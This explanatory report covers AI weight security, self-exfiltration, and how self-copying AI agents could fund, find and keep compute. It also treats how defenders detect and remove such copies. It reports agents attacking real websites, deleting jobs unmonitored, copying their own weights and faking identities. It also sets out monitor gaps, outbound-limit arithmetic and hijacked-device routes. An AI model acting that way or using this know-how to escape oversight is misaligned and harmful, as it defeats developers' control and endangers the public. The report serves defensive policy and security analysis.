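Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a tier in the company's own policy, not a level on RAND's scale, but the two can be compared by the attackers they cover. ASL-3 is meant to protect the weights against activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack widely without a particular target. It doesn't cover states that single out Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the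 weights.

RAND's SL3 covers most of the same outsiders, but one of its main goals is to reduce the risk from insiders. ASL-3's stated aims therefore fall somewhat short of SL3 on insiders and well short of SL4. It is harder to say how fully Anthropic achieves those aims. Outside auditors reviewed the design and suggested important improvements, and the company holds several certificates for general security practice, but neither the review nor the certificates rate its security on RAND's scale.

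Little had changed by the summer of 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that month, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could protect its weights against nation-state attackers using new methods. This would put every leading developer below SL5 and probably below SL4. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' defences, so its statement is stronger evidence about itself than about them, especially as the admission is unflattering. Anthropic listed ten main controls and attached caveats to six, but removed the caveats from the public version without saying which six they concerned.

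Outsiders mostly have to guess at other developers' security levels. Lisa Thiergart explained RAND's levels in a talk called *Security*, and before giving her own estimate she noted that this is "not publicly stated anywhere". She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected that to become rarer. A company that allowed this would not meet RAND's list for SL2.

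Commercial pressure is one reason for the slow progress. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic now thinks some safety commitments, such as meeting one of RAND's security levels, make sense only if its competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 policy names SL4 and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

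### When the AI is the insider

RAND had human attackers in mind, but an AI that works for its developer is already inside the developer's systems, often with an employee's permissions. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) considers AI insiders in government agencies. It argues that the danger from a misaligned model can be indistinguishable in practice from that posed by human staff, and that insider-risk programmes have not yet adapted.

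Running on its weights doesn't give an AI access to them. The model takes in text and produces text, and it can't read out its weights, just as a person can't list the connections in their brain. It could reach the weight files only as an employee would, through tools and permissions that it was given or obtained improperly, so the measures that keep employees away from the files also apply to the AI. In AISI's 2025 tests, agents could get past simple defences around weights but struggled with realistic ones.

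If an agent works with the permissions of a researcher who can request access to systems that process weights, it is in much the same position as the sophisticated insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out. Anthropic wrote its definition of a sophisticated insider for people and doesn't say how it applies to Claude.

Two-party approval also works differently when AI does some of the checking. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly in less sensitive files. Two copies of one model might share a hidden motive, which is unlikely for two employees, so the rule protects the weights from a misaligned AI only if at least one approver is a person who checks carefully. Anthropic has found that people become less careful when they approve Claude's commands, probably because very few of those commands are malicious.

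A developer can monitor and test its AI in ways it can't with a burglar or an employee. It can read the model's written reasoning, record every action, and give thousands of copies staged opportunities to misbehave before giving any copy real access. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 might copy weights to an outside server and keep itself running there. The company rated the security around the weights as only a "weak" mitigating factor. It gave "moderate" ratings to its monitoring of the model, the model's apparent lack of any goal of escaping, and the limited harm the model could do after escaping.

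Anthropic argued that to start an exfiltration, the model would have to take a few highly suspicious actions, would probably have to plan them openly in its written reasoning, and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. If an attempt failed, Anthropic thought it would more likely than not detect the failure through monitoring in time to add further protection. This assessment applied to the February model, and Anthropic warned that small changes in training could make its evidence about the model's motives out of date.

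A second AI does most of the monitoring by reading what Claude has done. It caught 91% of 187 staged attacks, but the researchers generated part of that material with an older model, so a current model might be harder to catch. The monitoring also doesn't cover everything. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes unmonitored agents working on a cluster with very sensitive resources, where one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, whereas a theft of weights would have left no such damage to alert them. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake, but has no monitoring record to check.

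thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is "unconvinced that they can reliably stop future self-exfiltration". He points to a test in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and attacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by the events at OpenAI. The example concerns a test environment and not the systems that hold weights, but it does weaken the argument that the company would notice if something went badly wrong.

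### How long does it take to copy a model?

The effect of an outbound limit is easy to calculate:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data may leave

At 1 megabyte a second, a terabyte takes about 11.6 days to transfer out. The 119-gigabyte model that Claude and GPT copied in Palisade's test would take about 33 hours. The next table adds a looser and a tighter limit, along with the 50 kilobytes of text that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another.

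| Limit | 1 terabyte | 119 gigabytes | 50 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 3.3 hours | 0.005 seconds |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 33 hours | 0.05 seconds |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 116 days | 14 days | 0.5 seconds |

A limit on copying speed only delays a theft, so its value depends on how quickly someone reacts. In July 2026, OpenAI took 12 days from the start of its hacking tests to begin tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Copying a one-terabyte model at 1 megabyte a second takes about 11.6 days, so a reaction that slow would come slightly too late. For copying to take longer than 12 days, the limit would have to be below about 0.96 megabytes a second for a terabyte and below about 0.11 for 119 gigabytes.

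This comparison may be too pessimistic. Anthropic reports that introducing limits forced it to learn how data was flowing out of its systems, which made it better at detecting and responding to intrusions. The calculation also assumes that the limit covers all outgoing data. A developer that doesn't know every route out of its network can't be sure of the true rate.

The limit on outgoing data has to be high enough to let the service reply to its customers. A service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of replies a day averages about 11.6 megabytes a second, so it couldn't operate under a total limit of 1 megabyte a second. Developers can set much tighter limits on machines that only store the weights. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to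 legitimate use.

One defense is to check whether outgoing replies are what the model would have produced. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that, for a service of that size, such checks could lengthen the time needed to covertly extract a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) concludes that checking can slow the loss of large files but can't stop it completely, since a server has to send replies, and that it doesn't protect small secrets.

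Limits on outbound data therefore protect a large model much better than a small one, and they don't protect a few pages of text at all. For now, this suits the danger fairly well, because the most capable models are also very large. Anthropic doesn't require ASL-3 protection for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. But the limits will become less adequate as small models improve, and one model that copied itself in Palisade's test had only 27 billion weights. If a developer decided that a closed model of that size was dangerous, an outbound limit would give the developer hours to react, compared with days or weeks for a frontier model.

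### Theft, leaks and distillation

None of these defences matters for an open-weight model, so RAND excluded such models from its report. RAND thought developers should weigh the risks before publishing the weights, since publication can't be undone.

People can also take weights that a developer meant to keep to itself, and past leaks did not require a capable AI. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. It cited press reports from 2023 and 2024 about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

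Misuse of a model through the developer's service is less serious than theft of its weights, because the developer can end it. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, and the contractors never reached the weights.

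Cloud partners also make weights harder to protect, because a developer doesn't run all the buildings where its weights are stored. Anthropic offers Claude through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It requires partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including restricted access, audit logs and protection against insiders. But it expects the problem to grow as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies in quality. A partner with weaker security would hold the kind of less secure second copy that RAND warned about.

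Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so the new model picks up some of the original's abilities without anyone needing access to the original's weights. Collecting the outputs looks like ordinary use because they are replies the developer chose to send. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in a high-risk area such as hacking. If each transcript were 50 kilobytes (a figure assumed for illustration), 10,000 of them would total half a gigabyte and take about eight minutes to transfer at 1 megabyte a second.

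A different defence is needed here, and Anthropic's is to make the transcripts less useful for training other models. Customers see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, and for Claude Fable 5 a small model also rewrites much of the text between the agent's actions. When Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts, those models gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking than they would have from unaltered ones, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes the defence as "not yet highly robust" against people who deliberately try to get around it.

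A distilled model has different weights from the original and usually less ability, so it isn't a copy of the AI in METR's sense. That difference is important to someone worried about a particular AI with particular goals, but much less so to someone worried about any capable AI running outside its developer's control.

The methods used to build a model are even harder to contain than its weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can leak in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to cover them. Anyone who obtained these methods would still have to train a model, which takes far more computing power than running a stolen one.

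These routes also affect one another. Anthropic expects its model weights to become a more attractive target as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, because stealing the weights will be one of the few remaining ways to use its models without safeguards.

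## Can a rogue AI be denied computers and money?

A set of weights, whether stolen or downloaded, does nothing until a computer runs it. The computer needs enough memory to hold the weights, a processor fast enough to be useful, and electricity. Somebody also has to pay for all this, whether or not they know it.

### What a running copy costs

Memory usually determines which machines can run a model. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of its runs in Palisade's test, has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. That fits on a single A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

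Electricity is a minor expense. An A100 draws up to about 400 watts, so running one all year at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour costs at most about $525. Renting one costs far more, because the rent also pays for the hardware. Air and colleagues put the rent at $1 to $2 an hour, which comes to about $8,800 to $17,500 a year.

A copy that rents its hardware and has no savings lasts only if

income per hour ≥ rent per hour + other costs per hour

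Excluding other costs, which might include money lost when a company closes an account, one A100 costs $8,760 to $17,520 a year. A full-time worker on the US federal minimum wage earns about $15,000 a year, so an AI that could find and keep lawful work at that wage would come close to supporting itself.

Larger models have to earn more:

| Model | Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
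| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | $1–2 | $8,760–17,520 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s, a newer and faster processor | $5–8 | $43,800–70,080 |
| A frontier model with 5 trillion weights | At least 63 A100s | $63–126 | $550,000–1.1 million |

The last row is a rough estimate based on Nolan's figure for the size of some frontier models, assuming one byte per weight and Palisade's price for an A100. All three rows show the cost of running one copy of the weights, which can usually serve several agents at once, so the rent per agent could be much lower.

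Savings or stolen money can delay the need for income. With $5,000 and no income, a copy could rent one A100 for about three and a half to seven months. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same sum in the METR test where it earned nothing in four days. Four days on one A100 would have cost $96 to $192, though a model like Opus probably needs much more hardware. Four days is also a short time to start a business, so the test is weak evidence of what an AI could earn in a year.

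To multiply, a copy has to earn more than its rent. If it saves the surplus until it can start another copy, then

time to fund a new copy = starting money ÷ (income − rent)

Suppose a copy earns $3 an hour, pays $2 an hour in rent, and gives each new copy its first month's rent of $1,460. It needs about 61 days to save that much. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, it needs only about 15 days, because the new copy needs half as much money and the old one saves twice as fast. A modest fall in prices could therefore speed up growth a great deal, provided the copies' income didn't also fall.

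### Will it get cheaper?

Smaller models are already reducing the cost. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often in Palisade's test than the older Qwen3.5-122B, and it ran on hardware that rents for about a quarter of the price. Air and colleagues add that it is small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards, according to a threshold set by the research group Epoch AI. An AI running on somebody's gaming computer would not have to pay to rent hardware.

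Rents may go up. Clark reports Dwarkesh Patel's argument that processors will become more expensive as AI gets better at using them. Patel reasons that if an AI as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, that H100 should rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. This would raise the break-even point from about $1.90 an hour to about $28.50.

If Patel is right, greater ability wouldn't necessarily make it easier for a rogue AI to support itself. It would have to bid for processors against companies that run equally good models and don't have to hide. It might break even only on work that those companies refuse to do, such as crime. But this is a forecast about a shortage of fast processors, and it matters less for a small model that can run on older ones.

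People also have a motive to help a copy that earns more than its rent, because whoever controls it can keep the difference. One commenter on an essay about ARA therefore expected businesses to run growing numbers of self-financing AIs before any AI did so alone. Such a business would have real staff and documents, so an identity check would not stop it.

### Identity checks

An AI without human help would have to pass those checks itself, and no model AISI tested in early 2025 could. The simulated check was simple, asking for a photograph of a face and a matching identity card, and the models' forgeries were crude.

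AISI expected later models to do better, but it does not seem to have published a newer score. In 2026, agents in other tests and incidents invented identities and created fake profiles. A fake profile is much easier to produce than a document a bank would accept, so those cases don't show whether models could now pass.

Even the 2025 failure is only partly reassuring, because the same models could handle cryptocurrency and were good at using cloud providers' websites. An AI that can pay without a bank can avoid the bank's document check and rent computers from a company that doesn't require documents.

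### What cloud providers have to check

The latest US rule on cloud computing applies according to where a customer's company is headquartered. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to companies whose parent is headquartered there. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it wants to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by using chips remotely in other countries.

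A rogue AI would hardly ever trigger this rule, because it has no headquarters and the threshold is high. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. An A100 has about 5,000 units, so reaching the threshold would take about 2,400 A100s in one data centre or in several linked ones. The law firm's account includes no requirement that providers verify every customer's identity.

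The rule may help indirectly. A data-centre operator now has to find out who owns its largest customers, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to review how they vet customers. Such vetting would make it harder for an AI to rent thousands of processors under a false name, but would do little to stop it from renting ten.

### Can governments stop an AI from paying for computers?

People disagreed about this well before the new rule. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that people in AI safety discussed ARA too little and should make a non-proliferation treaty one of their main proposals, because he thought a point of no return was approaching. In the comments on LessWrong, an online forum, readers debated how hard it would be to cut off a rogue AI's computing power.

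One commenter thought it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computers. The more work a group of rogue AIs did, the more visible it would become. The group would also have far less computing power than the leading developers, and would fall behind them unless something slowed the developers down. The commenter argued that if governments could agree on a slowdown that large, they could also agree to throttle rogue AIs.

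Others thought that controls on legitimate sales and rentals would be very difficult. They would have to cover all the many companies that sell or rent out machines with eight data-centre processors. A great many processors, including gaming cards, were already spread around the world untracked. Even if the United States and its allies became strict, the AI could get enough processors from a few countries with looser rules. One commenter had rented three eight-processor machines the week before without an identity check.

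The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The commenter who argued at greatest length that control would be hard did not expect rogue AIs to get even 5% of the world's processors, and thought governments could shut them out of most of the supply. The commenter also thought the AIs' position would get worse as countries handled new chips more carefully, but still argued that AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the whole world tried.

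Much of the dispute is about what "cut off" means. At Palisade's prices, running ten copies of a small model would cost $88,000 to $175,000 a year, an unremarkable bill for a small software company. Running a hundred thousand copies would cost $0.9 billion to $1.75 billion a year, and no provider could overlook a customer of that size. Payment controls could probably keep a rogue AI's operation small, but they are much less likely to shut it down entirely. People also disagree about whether keeping it small is enough. One commenter guessed that having powerful AIs on the loose would make a serious effort to slow AI development 20% less likely to work.

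Some of this has changed since 2024. One commenter assumed a rogue model would need 8 to 12 of the eight-processor machines, or 64 to 96 processors, but Palisade's smaller models need only one processor. These models are much less capable than the AI the commenters had in mind, but any control meant to stop them would have to track individual processors, including some in people's homes.

Changes in export law support the view that a rogue AI can be denied computers. The November rule applies to the chips it covers wherever they are, even when their owner transfers them or changes their use. The US government could in principle use the same method to demand identity checks from data centres in countries with loose rules, but it would still have to know where the chips are. The rule adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because chips sent there might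 end up elsewhere, so BIS evidently doubts that it can track them all.

### Computers that nobody rents out

Hijacking avoids both the rent and the identity check, and the machine's owner pays for the hardware and electricity. The most useful machines to hijack would be servers with data-centre processors, which Air and colleagues considered hard to find. Their owners also have a reason to notice, because a processor doing someone else's work costs them a dollar or two an hour.

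Cheap household devices are plentiful, and hardly anyone monitors them. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one controller) of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the takedown probably also cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other compromised systems, including karaoke machines and healthcare devices.

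Those TV boxes came with the malicious software already installed, so nobody had to break into them. Google blamed the manufacturer, which it said had sold criminals access to the devices. 华尔街见闻 mentions a British law against weak default passwords as one defence against AI worms. Such a law makes break-ins harder, but it cannot protect buyers from the manufacturer.

Models run slowly on such devices. The 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment together produced 0.39 tokens a second. Each box held only a few layers of the model. *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 差评, explains that each box had to wait for the one before it to finish. Splitting a model this way solves the memory problem but leaves most of the boxes idle most of the time.

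A smaller model would run faster but be less capable. *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (爱范儿, 2026) describes two conditions a model would have to meet to spread across these devices. It has to be small enough to run on them, which means about 30 billion weights or fewer even when many boxes share it, and capable enough to break into new devices and get itself running there. So far, no model in Anthropic's tests has met both conditions.

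Saxton tried something far smaller on the cheap computer that runs part of his house. The computer has 4 gigabytes of memory, the same as one TV box. He installed a model with one billion weights, compressed to 768 megabytes, and gave it three devices to control. It correctly interpreted "about a third" as 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list and does not exist. A model that makes mistakes like this would not get far setting up inference on an unfamiliar machine.

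Hijacked boxes would save an AI little money. The Anthropic researchers estimate that two million of them could match about 40 H100s. At Palisade's prices, renting 40 H100s costs $0.9 million to $1.4 million a year, so each box would save the AI 44 to 70 cents a year in rent. The main advantage is that there is no seller to ask for identification or close the account.

### Could copies that slow do much harm?

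At 0.39 tokens a second, a group of 15 boxes produces about 34,000 tokens a day, or roughly 25,000 words. That is more than almost any person writes. But an agent also writes out its reasoning, its commands and its failed attempts, so the total for a single job can be large:

| Tokens the agent has to produce | Time at 0.39 tokens a second |
|---|---|
| 200 (a short message) | 8.5 minutes |
| 50,000 | 36 hours |
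| 1,000,000 | 30 days |

These times leave out reading, which can also be slow on weak hardware. If an agent had to produce about 50,000 tokens to copy itself (a figure assumed for illustration), each copy would take at least a day and a half. That is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a population would take days to double. With a doubling time of three days, one group of boxes would need about 51 days to become the 133,000 groups that two million devices could support, if nobody interfered.

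An agent that takes 43 minutes to write a 1,000-token reply would be too slow for work that needs quick reactions, such as keeping up with a security team that is changing passwords and disconnecting machines. Even with two million boxes, it could not compete with a developer's own agents at AI research.

Slow copies could not simply get help from a faster and better model. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers let a model with nine billion weights ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice when it got stuck setting up inference. This made no difference, because the small model understood its problem too poorly to ask a useful question. This was only one small model and one kind of task, and a better small model might ask better questions.

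However, a botnet can do a lot of damage without any intelligence. The one that Google dismantled was used to commit advertising fraud and to rent out victims' internet connections to people who wanted to hide where their traffic came from. Krebs on Security calls such rental services a major source of malicious traffic, including attempts to take over people's accounts. The harm depends on how many connections the botnet controls, not on how fast its devices could run a language model.

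Even a slow model could make a botnet like this harder to remove because, as Zhou and Freeman point out, it could adapt to unfamiliar devices by itself. It could spend days on each device, as long as the botnet gained devices faster than it lost them.

Spam and scams also suit slow copies, because the work divides into many short messages. If the 133,000 groups wrote 200-token messages all day, they would produce about 22 million messages a day, which would add little to the billions of spam emails criminals already send daily. Messages tailored to each victim might do more harm than the same number of generic ones, but criminals can produce those faster by running an open-weight model on one rented processor.

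Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* goes much further, quoting a prediction that such a takeover could become possible within 6 to 12 months. The TV-box experiment doesn't support a claim that large. A swarm that powerful would need much faster machines, or agents much better at breaking into well-defended ones.

Cheap devices will likely get faster, though. 华尔街见闻 notes that speakers, robot vacuum cleaners and security cameras increasingly come with their own AI chips. These devices will run small models faster than a $55 TV box can, and their owners will probably monitor them no more closely.

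## Can copies that are already spreading be found and shut down?

Once an AI has copies on many computers, shutting down one of them no longer ends the incident. The outcome then depends on whether people remove copies faster than the remaining ones make more.

### The race between copying and removal

The simplest model of this race is the one biologists use for bacteria:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t)

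N(0) is the number of copies at the start, and N(t) is the number after t days. Each copy makes b new ones a day on average, and d is the daily rate at which people remove copies. The population shrinks only if d exceeds b.

Suppose that copies double every three days when nobody interferes. Then b is ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23 a day. At a constant removal rate d, the average copy survives for 1/d days, so defenders win only if this is less than about 4.3 days. A copy that lasts 4.3 days makes one new copy on average, which is the break-even point of R = 1 from the earlier discussion of loops.

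Security firms usually report medians instead of averages. If T is the doubling time without interference, and M is the time within which defenders remove half of any batch of copies, the same equation becomes

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/T − t/M)

and defenders break even when M equals T. The next table starts with 100 copies and keeps the three-day doubling time. Its figures of 14 and 122 days come from real break-ins, discussed below.

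| Time defenders take to remove half of a batch | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| They never remove any | 102,400 |
| 122 days | About 86,000 |
| 14 days | About 23,000 |
| 3 days | 100 |
| 2 days | 3 |

Defenders who take 14 days only lengthen the doubling time from 3 days to 3.8. Those who take two days reduce the number of copies, but slowly. If they started against 133,000 copies, the number that two million TV boxes might support, they would need about 102 days to get down to one. If they stopped there, that copy could multiply back to 133,000 in about 51 days.

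Luck also matters while the population is small, because defenders may happen to remove a copy before it reproduces. In this model, the chance that a single copy's descendants all die out is d/b when b is the larger rate. For defenders who take 14 days, the chance of eliminating every copy is about 21% if they start against one copy and about one in five million if they start against ten. Finding the first copy early therefore helps far more than finding one copy later.

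### What the model ignores

The equation lets the population grow forever, but an AI eventually runs out of suitable machines. Suppose there are K of them, and an attempt to copy fails whenever it reaches a machine that already has a copy. The growth rate is then

bN(1 − N/K) − dN

and the population settles at a fraction 1 − d/b of the machines. With a three-day doubling time and a 14-day median for removal, copies would occupy about 79% of them indefinitely. This assumes that a machine can catch the AI again after someone has cleaned it. If owners also fix the weakness that let the AI in, each cleaned machine leaves the pool for good and the AI can run out of places to go.

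Defences also vary between machines. Suppose that nine in ten copies land on well-run machines, where they last two days on average, and one in ten lands on a neglected machine, where it lasts 30. The average copy then survives 4.8 days, which is above the 4.3-day limit, so the population grows even though most owners respond quickly. Copies on neglected machines produce more than 60% of the new copies. The median survival time would not reveal this, since half of all copies would be gone within about two days.

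Both b and d can also change over time. The notes that Anthropic's small models left for later copies nearly doubled their success at setting up inference. If b rose in proportion, the average survival time that defenders could tolerate would fall from 4.3 days to 2.3. Defenders learn too, and anything they find out from one copy may help them remove thousands of others at once, which a constant d can't represent.

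### How fast is copying, and how fast is removal?

Published figures for copying speed differ widely. Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, in a setting where the agent already knew which server to attack. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for a population on cheap household devices.

The faster figure is the time one copy takes when everything goes well, which is different from b. A population that doubled every hour would grow from one copy to nearly 17 million in a day, and there are nowhere near that many vulnerable servers with the right processors. Searching for targets and failed attempts would slow the growth, but nobody has measured by how much. Still, an agent that found a cluster of suitable machines could take them over within hours. To stop an hourly doubling, defenders would have to shut down copies in less than about 87 minutes on average.

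Air and colleagues compare their copying time with the median of 10 days that companies took to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by Google's security firm Mandiant. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as IT workers under false identities. One family of malware went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Companies often keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found it they could no longer see how it had got in.

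These figures are an imperfect guide to d. They measure the time until somebody notices an intruder, and removal takes longer. Mandiant also can't count intrusions that nobody has found yet. Both make defenders look faster than they are. Criminals who demand a ransom also shorten the median by announcing themselves, which an AI may not do. But many of the slowest cases involved skilled people whose main aim was to stay hidden, and an AI that keeps breaking into new machines has many more chances to set off an alarm.

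Mandiant (2026) attributes the longer times largely to intruders who establish themselves on "edge devices", such as routers, that ordinary security software doesn't monitor. An AI on television boxes would have the same advantage, and their owners have no security teams. The 14-day figure comes from organisations that could call in professional investigators, so it is probably too low for television boxes.

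In the same data, the share of intrusions that organisations discovered themselves, rather than hearing about from someone else, rose from 43% in 2024 to 52%. Kutscher recommends treating minor alerts as warnings of something worse, because one criminal group now typically hands a compromised machine to another within 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. OpenAI had such an alert about three weeks before it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. At the speeds in the table, defenders who took that long would be too late to stop the copies from spreading.

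### What a defender can look for

An AI that carries its own weights is much bulkier than ordinary malicious software, and this makes it easier to see. Air and colleagues list four signs:

- large file transfers;
- unusual use of the specialised processors that run models;
- inference software that has newly started;
- scanning of the network for other machines.

None of these signs proves much by itself, because people who work with AI move large models between servers and start inference on them every day. The agents in Palisade's tests also varied how they moved files and set up the new machine, so defenders can't rely on a fixed pattern.

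The problem gets worse when rogue copies are rare. If 100 of a cloud provider's million machines run a rogue copy, an alarm that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Requiring two independent signs, each as accurate as that alarm, would cut the false alarms to about 100 while still catching 81 copies. But large transfers and heavy processor use aren't independent, because a legitimate installation of a model produces both. Signs of a break-in, such as network scanning followed by a login from an unexpected place, should help more, since installing a model normally involves neither.

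Household devices give a clearer signal. A television box usually receives video and has little reason to send a huge file to a stranger's television box. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that Anthropic's researchers think internet providers could spot such transfers and quarantine the customers concerned. Providers would have time to act, since the researchers expect each copy to take a day or more. But they may not want to, because they would be cutting off paying customers who had done nothing wrong and would probably complain.

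### What happened to ordinary botnets and worms

Defenders have fought spreading software for decades, and three well-documented cases went very differently.

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded money, spread around the world on 12 May 2017. A researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address that same day, and this turned out to be a kill switch, because the worm stopped whenever it got an answer. That ended the main outbreak within hours, but many machines were still vulnerable because their owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had published two months earlier. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

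Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware, took much longer to stop. German police began investigating it in August 2018, and in January 2021 authorities in eight countries took over the servers that controlled it. They redirected the infected computers to their own servers, and in April they used that connection to make Emotet uninstall itself. This was about as complete as a takedown gets, but the people who knew how to build Emotet were still around, and a new version appeared that November, spread with the help of a different botnet.

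Machines infected with Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, looked for instructions at a changing list of web addresses. To cut the worm off from its controllers, a coalition of companies and internet authorities worked out the list in advance and registered or blocked the addresses. The worm's makers eventually abandoned it, but Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference, and the worm was disappearing more slowly than people were replacing computers that ran old versions of Windows.

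In all three cases, defenders succeeded quickly by targeting something every infected machine depended on, either a single web address or a set of servers. Cleaning the machines one by one was slow and mostly failed. This mattered little for Conficker, because the worm stayed idle without instructions.

### What changes when the software can reason

A self-contained AI would not need outside instructions. Once Palisade's agents had copied their weights to a new machine, the copy could run there and attack other machines without contacting anyone, so there was no control server to seize. A population of such copies would resemble the million Conficker-infected machines that the worm's operators abandoned, except that each copy could still select new actions.

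Some AI copies would share a dependency, such as the company that serves an OpenClaw agent's model. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, cleaning one machine with a good processor could also stop the copies on several small devices that relied on it for inference. Defenders would want to find out early whether the copies they faced shared a dependency.

Patching would also work less well against an AI that tailors its attack to each machine, because fixing one flaw protects the machine only if it has no others the AI can use. Patches often come late, too. Kutscher estimates that attackers in 2025 typically began exploiting a flaw seven days before its patch came out, even though, in Mandiant's view, AI was not yet the cause of their break-ins.

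The largest unknown is how an AI would react to attempts to find it and shut it down. Air and colleagues expect that AI could help a worm evade defenders and persist while they respond, but neither their experiment nor the other end-to-end tests included defenders. METR judged in early 2026 that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust, which is some evidence against that expectation, though METR was assessing deployments inside AI companies.

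Reasoning also has disadvantages for the AI. The AI needs gigabytes of weights and a machine that can run them, while ordinary malware can hide in a file smaller than a photograph. A model may also make mistakes that fixed code would not. If it runs on open weights, defenders can run the same model in a laboratory and watch how it behaves when they remove its copies, which they could not do with the people behind Emotet. These tests could show defenders the model's habits, but would not predict every move, since the same model can act differently each time.

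Anthropic's researchers want people to make devices harder to infect, but they don't expect that to be enough. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". That seems reasonable given how Conficker ended. A permanent population of slow, weak copies would be a nuisance that internet providers and device makers had to keep suppressing, but highly capable copies would be a more serious problem.

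### Measures of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do by itself at short notice against an AI that threatens a catastrophe and has spread around the world or is about to. The paper covers three options: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools that fight the rogue AI. Vermeer finds that none of them is likely to be reliable.

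The pulses would damage electronics on the ground, including the machines that run the AI. But a strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so blanketing the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may be similarly well shielded. The pulses would probably do more damage to the power grid, which people would need in order to respond. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

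An internet shutdown is meant to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

| Method | Main obstacle | What the AI might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the largest network companies from directing traffic | Most of them are probably outside the United States | Set up routes through smaller networks |
| Shut down the servers at the root of the system that turns names into numerical addresses | 12 organisations run them, three of them based abroad; stored records would keep much of the system working for about a day | Use numerical addresses directly |
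| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 cables, counting planned ones | Use satellites and private links |

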